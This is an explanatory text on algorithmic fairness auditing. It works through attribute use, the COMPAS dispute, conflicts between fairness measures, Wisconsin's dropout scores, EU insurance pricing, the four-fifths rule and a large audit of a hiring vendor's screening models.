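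Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this makes sense only if sex would stay the same thing when its links to everything else changed. They compare sex with religion, since belief in the Pope's authority is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it. Similarly, they argue, mathematics being "a male-y thing" is part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman. If they are right, the Austrian model's penalty of 0.14 for women did not measure the effect of being a woman on someone's prospects with everything else equal, because the equation also included care duties, occupation and gaps in employment, which are part of what it means to be a woman in that labour market.

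A defender of attribute-aware models can accept most of this objection. A prediction needs only a stable association, and women with a PCRA score of 11 have fewer new arrests than men with the same score, whatever sex is. Pearl also maintains that we can reason about changing one thing alone even if nobody can do it in practice. The objection doesn't support leaving sex out of the model either, since occupation and work history would remain. It does count against treating a coefficient for sex or race as a neutral fact about a person that is enough to settle the moral question. Anyone who wants to act on the difference in a particular decision still has to argue that doing so is acceptable.

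### Testing whether each group gains

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a minimum condition for using an attribute: every group that supplies it should get something in return. To check this, an auditor trains one extra model, with the same method and data but without the attribute. Each group's gain is then:

gain = group's error rate under the blind model − group's error rate under the aware model

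Using the attribute should not make predictions less accurate for any group, and no group should get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to a different one. If either condition fails, some people would do better to lie or leave the question blank.

A model can easily fail this test while its average accuracy improves. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with 101 people, retold here as screening for an illness. The blind model has no useful information about individuals, so it predicts "well", the more common outcome, for everybody.

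| Group | Ill | Well | Errors, blind model | Errors, aware model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The aware model adds one point for being young and one for being a woman, and predicts illness for anyone with at least one point. Accuracy rises from 50% to 76%. But young women get two points and none of them is ill, so their error rate rises from 0% under the blind model to 100%.

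The problem is how the model uses the attributes. In this population, being young or being a woman is associated with illness, but being both is not. A formula that only adds points cannot represent that, so it must get one of the four groups wrong, and it makes the fewest errors overall when that group is the smallest. Assigning separate points to each combination of age and sex would remove every error. An auditor who looked only at women and men, or only at young and older people, would see the number of errors stay about the same or fall in each group.

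The effects are smaller in real data. When Suriyakumar and colleagues added age and sex to a model for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing, the overall error rate in the training data fell from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women aged 60 and over, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In a dataset of 1,152 people, these increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one more among the men. The researchers also found such effects in test data, but when differences are this small, an auditor needs a statistical test before concluding that adding the attributes made predictions worse for a group.

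In four of six clinical datasets, the standard way of adding group attributes to a logistic regression caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy for at least one group. None of the alternatives reliably avoided such losses. In the apnoea data, for example, training a separate model for each group cut overall test error by seven points but raised it by 7.8 points for the group that did worst, probably because some groups had too few people to learn from.

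If a group gets worse predictions when the model uses the attribute, the fix can be as simple as giving that group the blind model's predictions. Detecting these cases is harder, because with six groups the two conditions require 36 comparisons and some will look bad by chance. An auditor should therefore correct for the number of tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend including race in a clinical model only if there is evidence of a gain. They would still collect data on race, because it is needed to measure how well the model works for each group.

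The test assumes that people want accurate predictions about themselves. Patients usually do, but the man with a PCRA score of 11 would be better off with the blind model's underestimate. If adding sex made predictions more accurate for men, he would belong to a group that the test counts as having benefited. So the test can reveal a pointless use of an attribute, but passing it is weak evidence of fairness when a more accurate score can lead to someone losing money or liberty.

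### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to calculate how likely each middle school student was to finish high school on time. DEWS used more than 40 inputs, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, as well as race, sex and family income. According to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, it included the demographic attributes so that the model would compare each student with the most similar students possible.

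The score ran from 0 to 100. Students received a "high risk" label if their score was below the threshold of 78.5 even after adding a margin of error, usually about three points. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new students to look at first.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 students with their outcomes. The labels did separate students by risk, with 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. Most students labeled high-risk therefore still graduated on time.

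DEWS's errors differed by race. In April 2023, Todd Feathers reported in The Markup on an internal state analysis in which the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite disparity. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students around 60, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first.

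Both findings can be true. In 2019–20, 75% of Black students in Wisconsin and 94% of white students graduated on time. A group with a lower graduation rate has more members with low scores, including many who will graduate. The model can therefore label a larger share of that group's future graduates high-risk, even if it gives the group's members higher scores than other students with the same real risk. In the example of the 80% students, scores of 35 and 60 are both low enough for a high-risk label, so the students would differ only in their place in the queue.

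Non-white students were harmed more by their lower place in the queue if the high-risk label led to effective help, and more by being labeled so often if the label only gave them a reputation. The state told schools to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never prescribed what schools should do for these students and kept no systematic record of what schools did.

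Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect by comparing students just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise nearly identical. They estimated that being labeled high risk instead of moderate risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The comparison doesn't measure the label's effect on students far from the cut-off, or the effect of using race to produce the label.

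A second comparison is more useful for deciding whether to use race. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the inputs and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. Among the 11% of students each model ranked at highest risk, 61% of the full model's group and 68% of the school-level model's group graduated on time. If help raises the chance of graduating by about five points for anyone not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. The state could have found suitable students without knowing any individual student's race.

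That conclusion needs qualifying. The school-level model still used the racial make-up of districts, so it moved the demographic assumption from the student to the place. It also left out struggling students in good schools: about 10% of the test group had a predicted chance of graduating below 90% under the full model but were not on the school-level list. If help works best for the students at greatest risk, the full model has an advantage that the calculation leaves out. The comparison also removed every individual input at once, so it doesn't show what race alone contributed.

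American law makes the missing evidence of benefit more serious. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes the legal standard that government use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest." Preventing dropout is plausibly such an interest, but Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson that stigma without a demonstrable benefit could amount to a civil rights violation. He suggested using aggregate data where that would serve the purpose. On 12 October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from its dashboards and told schools to rely on local data while it considered new tools.

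### When accuracy is no defence: insurance in the European Union

Wisconsin had trouble showing that race was useful, but European insurers could easily show that sex was. Young men have more car accidents than young women, and women live longer than men, which affects the cost of life insurance and pensions. A 2004 European directive required equal premiums for men and women in principle, but let member states permit proportionate differences based on accurate statistics. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exemption.

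On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption, with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the directive was meant to ensure equal treatment in insurance, and that an exemption with no end date would let states put off that goal indefinitely. The Court did not say that the statistics were wrong. Its Advocate General, Juliane Kokott, had gone further in her opinion, arguing that many differences insurers attribute to sex come from habits and from social and economic conditions, and that sex is merely easier to record.

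Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 young men who cost it €800 a year each and 1,000 young women who cost it €500 each. If everyone pays the same price, that price is €650, and each woman pays €150 more than she costs. If 200 of the women give up driving because of the price, the insurer has to charge about €667 to break even. Ignoring sex when setting prices therefore leaves women worse off in this example. The court accepted such losses for the sake of a principle, which is the opposite of what Corbett-Davies and colleagues would recommend.

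After the ruling, insurers could still use some factors that correlate with sex. The European Commission's December 2011 guidelines allowed them to price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, provided that engine size was a real risk factor in its own right. This condition is close to the proxy test of checking whether an input still predicts the outcome within each group. Insurers could also keep collecting data on customers' sex and using it to estimate their own total costs, but they could not charge two otherwise identical customers different prices because of their sex.

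### Language models that ignore relevant differences

In the cases so far, somebody decided whether to put an attribute into a formula. People who use a language model often mention their sex, religion or nationality in the question, and the developer has to decide when the answer should depend on it. Treating everyone alike is sometimes a mistake. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American conscription, which applies to men and not to women. If a model gave a man and a woman the same answer about whether they could be conscripted, it would misinform one of them.

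Wang and colleagues call the ability to make such distinctions difference awareness, and tested ten models for it on 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some of the questions have a factual answer, such as the one about conscription, and a developer can check that answer against a statute. Others depend on values, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one, and a developer has to defend the answer as a moral position. Wang and colleagues distinguish both kinds from tests that only measure which traits a model associates with which group.

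In their results, difference awareness was a separate dimension of fairness, and existing methods for reducing bias could weaken it. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Any developer who rewards a model for giving identical answers about different groups still runs this risk, because the reward also penalises correct answers where the law or the facts differ between those groups.

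## Choosing a fairness measure that fits the decision

An auditor also needs a way to measure whether a system treats groups fairly, but common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. Both organisations analysed the same defendants, from Broward County in Florida, but compared different rates.

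### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the journalists also needed to count the errors.

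ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
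| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the false positive rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company relied on the last row of the table, the positive predictive value (PPV), or the share of positive predictions that prove right. This was about equal for both groups. Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranked defendants equally well regardless of race. Its earlier study put the chance of ranking a random pair correctly at 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower, at 62.5% and 62.3%.

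Both sides were right about the rate they chose. But COMPAS did badly on Northpointe's preferred measure when ProPublica compared men and women. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made an error in building its dataset that raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high, but the error hardly affects the false positive rates that ProPublica complained about.

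### Five measures and what they miss

Bian and You list 20 measures of fairness, but most disputes involve the five below. In the formulas, D = 1 means a positive prediction or decision, Y = 1 means the outcome occurs, S is the score, A is the person's group, and P is probability.

| Measure | What must be equal for every group a | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 given A = a) | Equal selection rates |
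| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A = a) | Equal true positive rates |
| Equalised odds | P(D = 1 given Y = y, A = a), for y = 0 and y = 1 | Equal true and false positive rates |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, A = a) | Equal PPVs |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, A = a), for every score s | The same score means the same risk |

An audit report should also spell out which people it compares, because the names of fairness measures do not always mean the same thing. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates.

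**Demographic parity** does not use the recorded outcome, so auditors can check it when outcomes are missing, as in the DUO audit, but cannot use it to detect mistakes. A fraud office that investigates the 100 most suspicious people in one group and 100 random people in another group of the same size still satisfies demographic parity.

Checking for **equal opportunity** requires knowing everyone for whom the outcome occurs, including those the system did not flag. A fraud office rarely has this information. The measure also ignores false accusations, which equalised odds takes into account.

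Checking **equalised odds** requires knowing the correct outcome for everybody. The measure cannot show why error rates differ, since groups can have different error rates even if the institution holds them to the same standard.

**Predictive parity** is easier to check because it needs outcomes only for people with a positive prediction. Even these outcomes can be missing. If a judge detains a high-risk defendant, nobody learns what he would have done if released. The measure also doesn't count the people the system missed. If the system flags only one person in a group, correctly, and misses 99 other real cases, its positive predictive value (PPV) for that group is 100%.

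**Calibration** can only be checked with outcomes at every score, and it does not guarantee that the scores are any good. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that even a score that ranks everyone in reverse order of risk can be calibrated in this sense, because people with the same score still have the same risk.

Errors in the recorded outcome affect these measures differently. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 commit an offence, and a system flags 120 of them along with 80 innocent people. The true positive rate is 60%, the false positive rate 10% and the PPV 60%. Now suppose police arrest only half of the offenders, regardless of whether the system flagged them. An auditor who uses arrests as the outcome counts 100 offenders, 60 of them flagged, so the true positive rate is still 60%. But the false positive rate seems to be 140/900, or about 16%, and the PPV seems to be 30%.

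If police caught every offender in a second group that behaved identically, the system would wrongly appear twice as reliable for that group. Unequal arrest rates can also make a biased score look equally reliable for both groups. The PCRA results share this weakness. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites research that found equal false positive rates to be more robust to biased records than equal true positive rates. In this example, equal true positive rates are more robust, so an auditor has to work out which way the records are likely to be wrong.

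### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were asking for things that no imperfect score could provide together. Her proof uses an identity that holds for any group:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate. The identity comes from counting correct and wrong flags. The number of correct flags is the number of people for whom the outcome occurs times the true positive rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people for whom the outcome does not occur.

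The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people, with a true positive rate and a PPV of 60% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

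If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the system makes no false positives or never finds a real case. This difference in base rates explains much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If both groups had had the PPV and true positive rate of all Broward defendants together, about 61% and 63%, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

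Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. If both groups in the example had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, the system would flag 35% of the first group and 20% of the second. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Barocas and others have shown that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

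These results apply to exact equality, and the conflict shrinks as predictions improve. With a PPV and a true positive rate of 90%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 2.5% instead of 40% and 10%. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found that models can approximately satisfy several measures at once in practice, especially if the models are better. Criminal risk scores are less accurate than these 90% figures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

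### Unequal error rates under a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are often a poor sign of discrimination. Suppose that a court knows each defendant's true risk of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains everyone above 50%. In group A, 500 of 1,000 defendants have the higher risk. In group B, only 200 of 1,000 do. (The reoffending figures below are what would happen if the court released everyone.)

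| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detained | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Released | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, do not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. Whether a court applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, or at the margin. An error rate also includes people far from the threshold, so it changes with how many high-risk and low-risk people each group has. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

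To equalise the false positive rates, the court would have to treat people with the same risk differently. It could raise group B's rate to 33% by detaining 200 people with a risk of 20%, or lower group A's rate to 11% by releasing 333 people with a risk of 60%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of equalising false positive rates in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the right threshold for everyone were a 25% risk, equal false positive rates would require a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their 2018 paper reverses these two numbers, but its argument that white defendants would face an overly strict standard only works in this order.) They add that this would also harm Black communities, because the court would release more high-risk Black defendants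 and people usually commit violent crimes against someone they know.

This argument depends on the scores being right. If over-policing has inflated the records of group A, some members with an estimated risk of 60% may really have a risk of 40%, and the court would unknowingly be holding them to a stricter standard. To test this, an auditor can compare the two groups' outcomes among people with scores close to the threshold, using an outcome that depends little on policing, such as failure to appear in court.

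Even if the scores are right, people in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be in jail as those in group B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues care mainly about whether the court applies the same standard to everyone, while ProPublica cared about who suffers from the court's mistakes. Both concerns are reasonable, and more data would not settle which should come first.

A calibrated score can also discriminate. Suppose the court wants to favour group B and gives everyone in it the group's average risk, 28%. The score is still calibrated, because 28% of them would reoffend. But the court then releases everyone in group B, including 200 people with a risk of 60%, while still detaining people in group A with the same risk.

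### An experiment on what people consider fair

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three combined models. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

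When the separate models were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the model that kept the difference. Its lead over the compromise model was statistically significant, but its lead over the model with the higher accuracy for both races was mostly borderline. But when the race with better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, participants showed no clear preference. They seem to have been less willing to accept a gap that could be due to uneven data collection.

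The experiment suggests that people do not always equate fairness with equal numbers, but it is weak evidence on infra-marginality. Participants saw accuracy figures rather than base rates, and nobody in the scenario faced detention or lost a place to someone else. The winning option is also hard to defend, because 88% accuracy for both races would have been better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the original figures. Some may also have doubted that a model could reach 88% for both. Most participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average, so defendants or patients might answer differently.

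### Imposing a burden

When a positive prediction leads to detention, a fine or an investigation, the false positive rate is the best place to start, because it measures how often people who did nothing to justify the burden bear it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for detention for this reason. Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in false positive rates into a gap in punishment. If a higher-risk score added ten days in jail, the 21-point gap in Broward County would mean that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants spent about two more days in jail on average than white defendants.

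A group's false positive rate can fall while the group's situation gets worse. Suppose police in the invented example start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, which brings in another 400 defendants with a 20% risk of reoffending. The court releases them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 33% to 22% because 320 of the new defendants do not reoffend, but the court still wrongly detains the same 200 people. An auditor can guard against this by also reporting wrongful detentions as a share of the group's whole population, because that share would not change.

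Making predictions worse can also equalise false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the scores in the Broward data worse at separating low-risk from high-risk Black defendants, and the gap in false positive rates closed when their scores were barely better than random. The auditor should therefore check how well the score ranks people within each group, as well as its results near the threshold.

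### Giving help

If a positive prediction brings help, the worse mistake is usually to miss someone who needs it. The true positive rate is the share of people needing help whom the programme reaches. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, chose this measure for a programme in Johnson County, Kansas. The county's crisis team could contact 100 people a month, out of about 8,000 who had recently been in jail and had a history of mental health needs. A model ranked people by their risk of returning to jail within a year.

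Among people who returned to jail, the model selected white people at a 50% higher rate than non-white people. Using a different threshold for each group could remove this gap without lowering the overall share of correct predictions. Infra-marginality is less of an objection here than in detention, because the county would be changing who was offered help rather than locking up low-risk people to equalize rates between groups.

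But equal true positive rates do not guarantee equal benefit. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups will return to jail, and the team reaches 50 in each. If its help keeps 30% of those it reaches out of jail in one group and 10% in the other, perhaps because few counsellors speak the second group's language, then 15 people benefit in the first group and five in the second. Rodolfa and colleagues recognised that risk might not indicate who would benefit, so they ran a randomised trial with people at high, medium and low risk. Outreach worked best for those at the highest risk. This result also mattered for fairness, because the model ranked Black people less accurately than others in the middle and lower parts of the risk scale.

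A fairness measure can also fit a decision poorly when a positive decision harms some of the people who receive it. A loan helps a borrower who can repay it but can ruin one who cannot. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) therefore favours equal false positive rates for loans, where a false positive is a loan to someone who will default. It suggests that in medical diagnosis, missing a sick patient may be the worse mistake, so false negatives may matter more. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the standard measures implicitly assume that a positive decision does the same good or harm to everyone, whatever their outcome.

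### Ranking for a scarce place

When people compete for a fixed number of places, they are ranked by score. If two people have the same score but one of them is sicker or better qualified, the ranking is unfair to that person. The most relevant measure is therefore calibration near the cut-off, and the auditor should check it against the outcome the institution actually cares about. The hospital algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost was well calibrated for cost but put Black patients behind equally ill white patients.

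Calibration is less useful if the institution's records reflect past exclusion. If an employer's managers gave women poor ratings out of prejudice, a score can still predict those ratings perfectly for both sexes. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions from each group. Demographic parity does not rely on the old ratings, and it directly measures who gets the opportunities.

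But equal selection rates do not show whether the employer chose carefully. If it interviews the best 20% of men and a random 20% of women, the women it hires will do worse on average, which may strengthen the prejudice the policy was meant to overcome. Parity can also be an artefact of the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and others in which adjusting hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to produce parity. When the researchers measured again with data from an audit study, they still found a disparity of about 10%.

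In medicine, demographic parity can be the wrong goal. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that allocating medical resources by patients' risk factors violates it. If a disease is twice as common in one group as in another, a hospital that gave both groups equal shares of treatment would turn away sicker patients.

### The box-ticking objection

An institution can satisfy a required fairness measure without making its decisions fairer. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Fairness Theatre*, using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They built a model that predicted which students would complete their programmes, then applied six published methods for correcting its results. They assumed that the college could not change the model, as is common when a college buys one from a vendor.

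One correction method almost closed the gap in equal opportunity between women and men by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who went on to succeed, the share the model correctly identified rose from 96.6% to 99.8% for women and from 93.1% to 99.5% for men. But the share of struggling students it missed, who would have received no call from an adviser, also rose, from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

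Another method pushed every group towards the same rate of predicted success. The gap in this rate between international and domestic students fell from 16 points to 3. But the gap in equal opportunity grew from 6 points to 13, because the model now wrongly flagged half of the international students who would have succeeded, compared with 37% of the domestic ones. The method found many more struggling students in both groups, but it flagged about half of all students, and advisers could contact at most a quarter. These simulations show that a good result on one measure can hide serious harm, but they used only one college's records, so they can't show how often this happens.

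A longer list of measures does not fully solve the problem, since satisfying one measure can rule out satisfying another. People may also want different measures for different parts of the same decision. In a study of credit decisions, *I think this is fair* (2025), only six of 26 participants who focused on fair outcomes used the same measure throughout. One of the others chose equal opportunity for foreign workers but a version of demographic parity for gender.

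Not declaring a measure is worse, because the institution can then look at the results and report the most flattering rate. The choice can also go unnoticed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of criminal risk tools mostly use predictive parity and seldom report equalised odds. A review of 11 such studies found that pretrial tools generally worked about equally well across racial groups, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that other measures might have led to a different conclusion. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* argues that developers should choose deliberately and be open about what they give up, because no system can meet every standard.

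An institution can make it harder to treat the fairness check as a formality by publishing its choice of measure before it sees the results. It should say which mistake it considers worst and who suffers from it, which measure it will use and why, and how large a gap it will accept, expressed as either a difference or a ratio. False positive rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, as do rates of 41% and 40%, but the first pair has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of about 1.03. The institution should also commit to publishing the full counts for each group, whatever the results. ProPublica and Northpointe could argue about the same defendants because both had the counts. Anyone who prefers a different measure can also calculate it from them.

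## Choosing which groups to compare, and at what level

An auditor who publishes full counts still has to decide which groups to count, and whether to report the counts for each job separately or combined. Suppose an employer uses screening tests for two jobs, and each job draws 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
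| Job 1 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

The last column gives the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would report perfect equality, although each test heavily favours one group. The equal total does not help a member of group A who wants job 1.

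### The four-fifths rule

American regulators use an 80% threshold for such ratios, known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), regulators generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex or ethnic group. Both jobs in the example have ratios below 80%. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people or if a recruitment drive has brought in atypical applicants from one group.

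The guidelines apply the ratio first to the whole selection process for a job. If that process passes, regulators usually don't examine its separate stages. This can hide unfairness, just as adding up jobs can. Suppose the test for job 1 passes 500 people from group A and 700 from group B, and interviewers then hire 100 from each. The hiring rates are equal, but the test has turned away 200 more people from group A than from group B. An auditor checking the test needs the ratio for the test itself.

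The rule may not remain official policy for long. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reports a projected effective date of January 2027. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that they push employers to make decisions based on race by holding them liable for unequal results whatever their intent. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated this kind of liability as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

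The Justice Department's opinion also requires a complainant to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. Figures pooled across many jobs can't show which practice that was, so there is a case for counting job by job whichever side wins.

### Separating a gap from chance

A ratio of 0.71 means little until we know how many people it is based on. The usual check is a z-test, which divides the difference between two selection rates by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

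z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If two groups have the same chance of selection, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so auditors conventionally call a gap significant when z is outside that range. In job 1, p is 60%. The table compares the original employer, which had 1,000 applicants per group, with a smaller employer that has the same selection rates.

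| Applicants per group | z | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0.47 to 1.10 |

With 1,000 applicants per group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, and the whole interval lies below 0.8. With 30 per group, the same ratio could reflect a severe disparity or none. At these selection rates, the gap becomes statistically significant at about 47 applicants per group.

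Used alone, the four-fifths rule gives many wrong answers in small samples. If two groups of 30 both have a true selection rate of 60%, one group's observed rate will fall below four fifths of the other's more than a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* also concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair procedures as discriminatory. Adding the z-test removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the real gaps. If the true rates are 50% and 70% and each group has 30 applicants, the test will miss the difference about two thirds of the time.

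In very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Auditors therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z before flagging a disparity.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied both conditions to the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

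Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job, contrasted with random profiles from its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject the rest without human review.

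The model therefore predicts resemblance to current staff, which is not the same as doing the job well. If an employer's staff come mostly from one group, and groups differ on average in how they play, the model can learn to favour that group without any demographic input. The company knows of this risk and tries to remove such bias from every model.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics researchers had reported in an earlier study. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately.

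| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if the models had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

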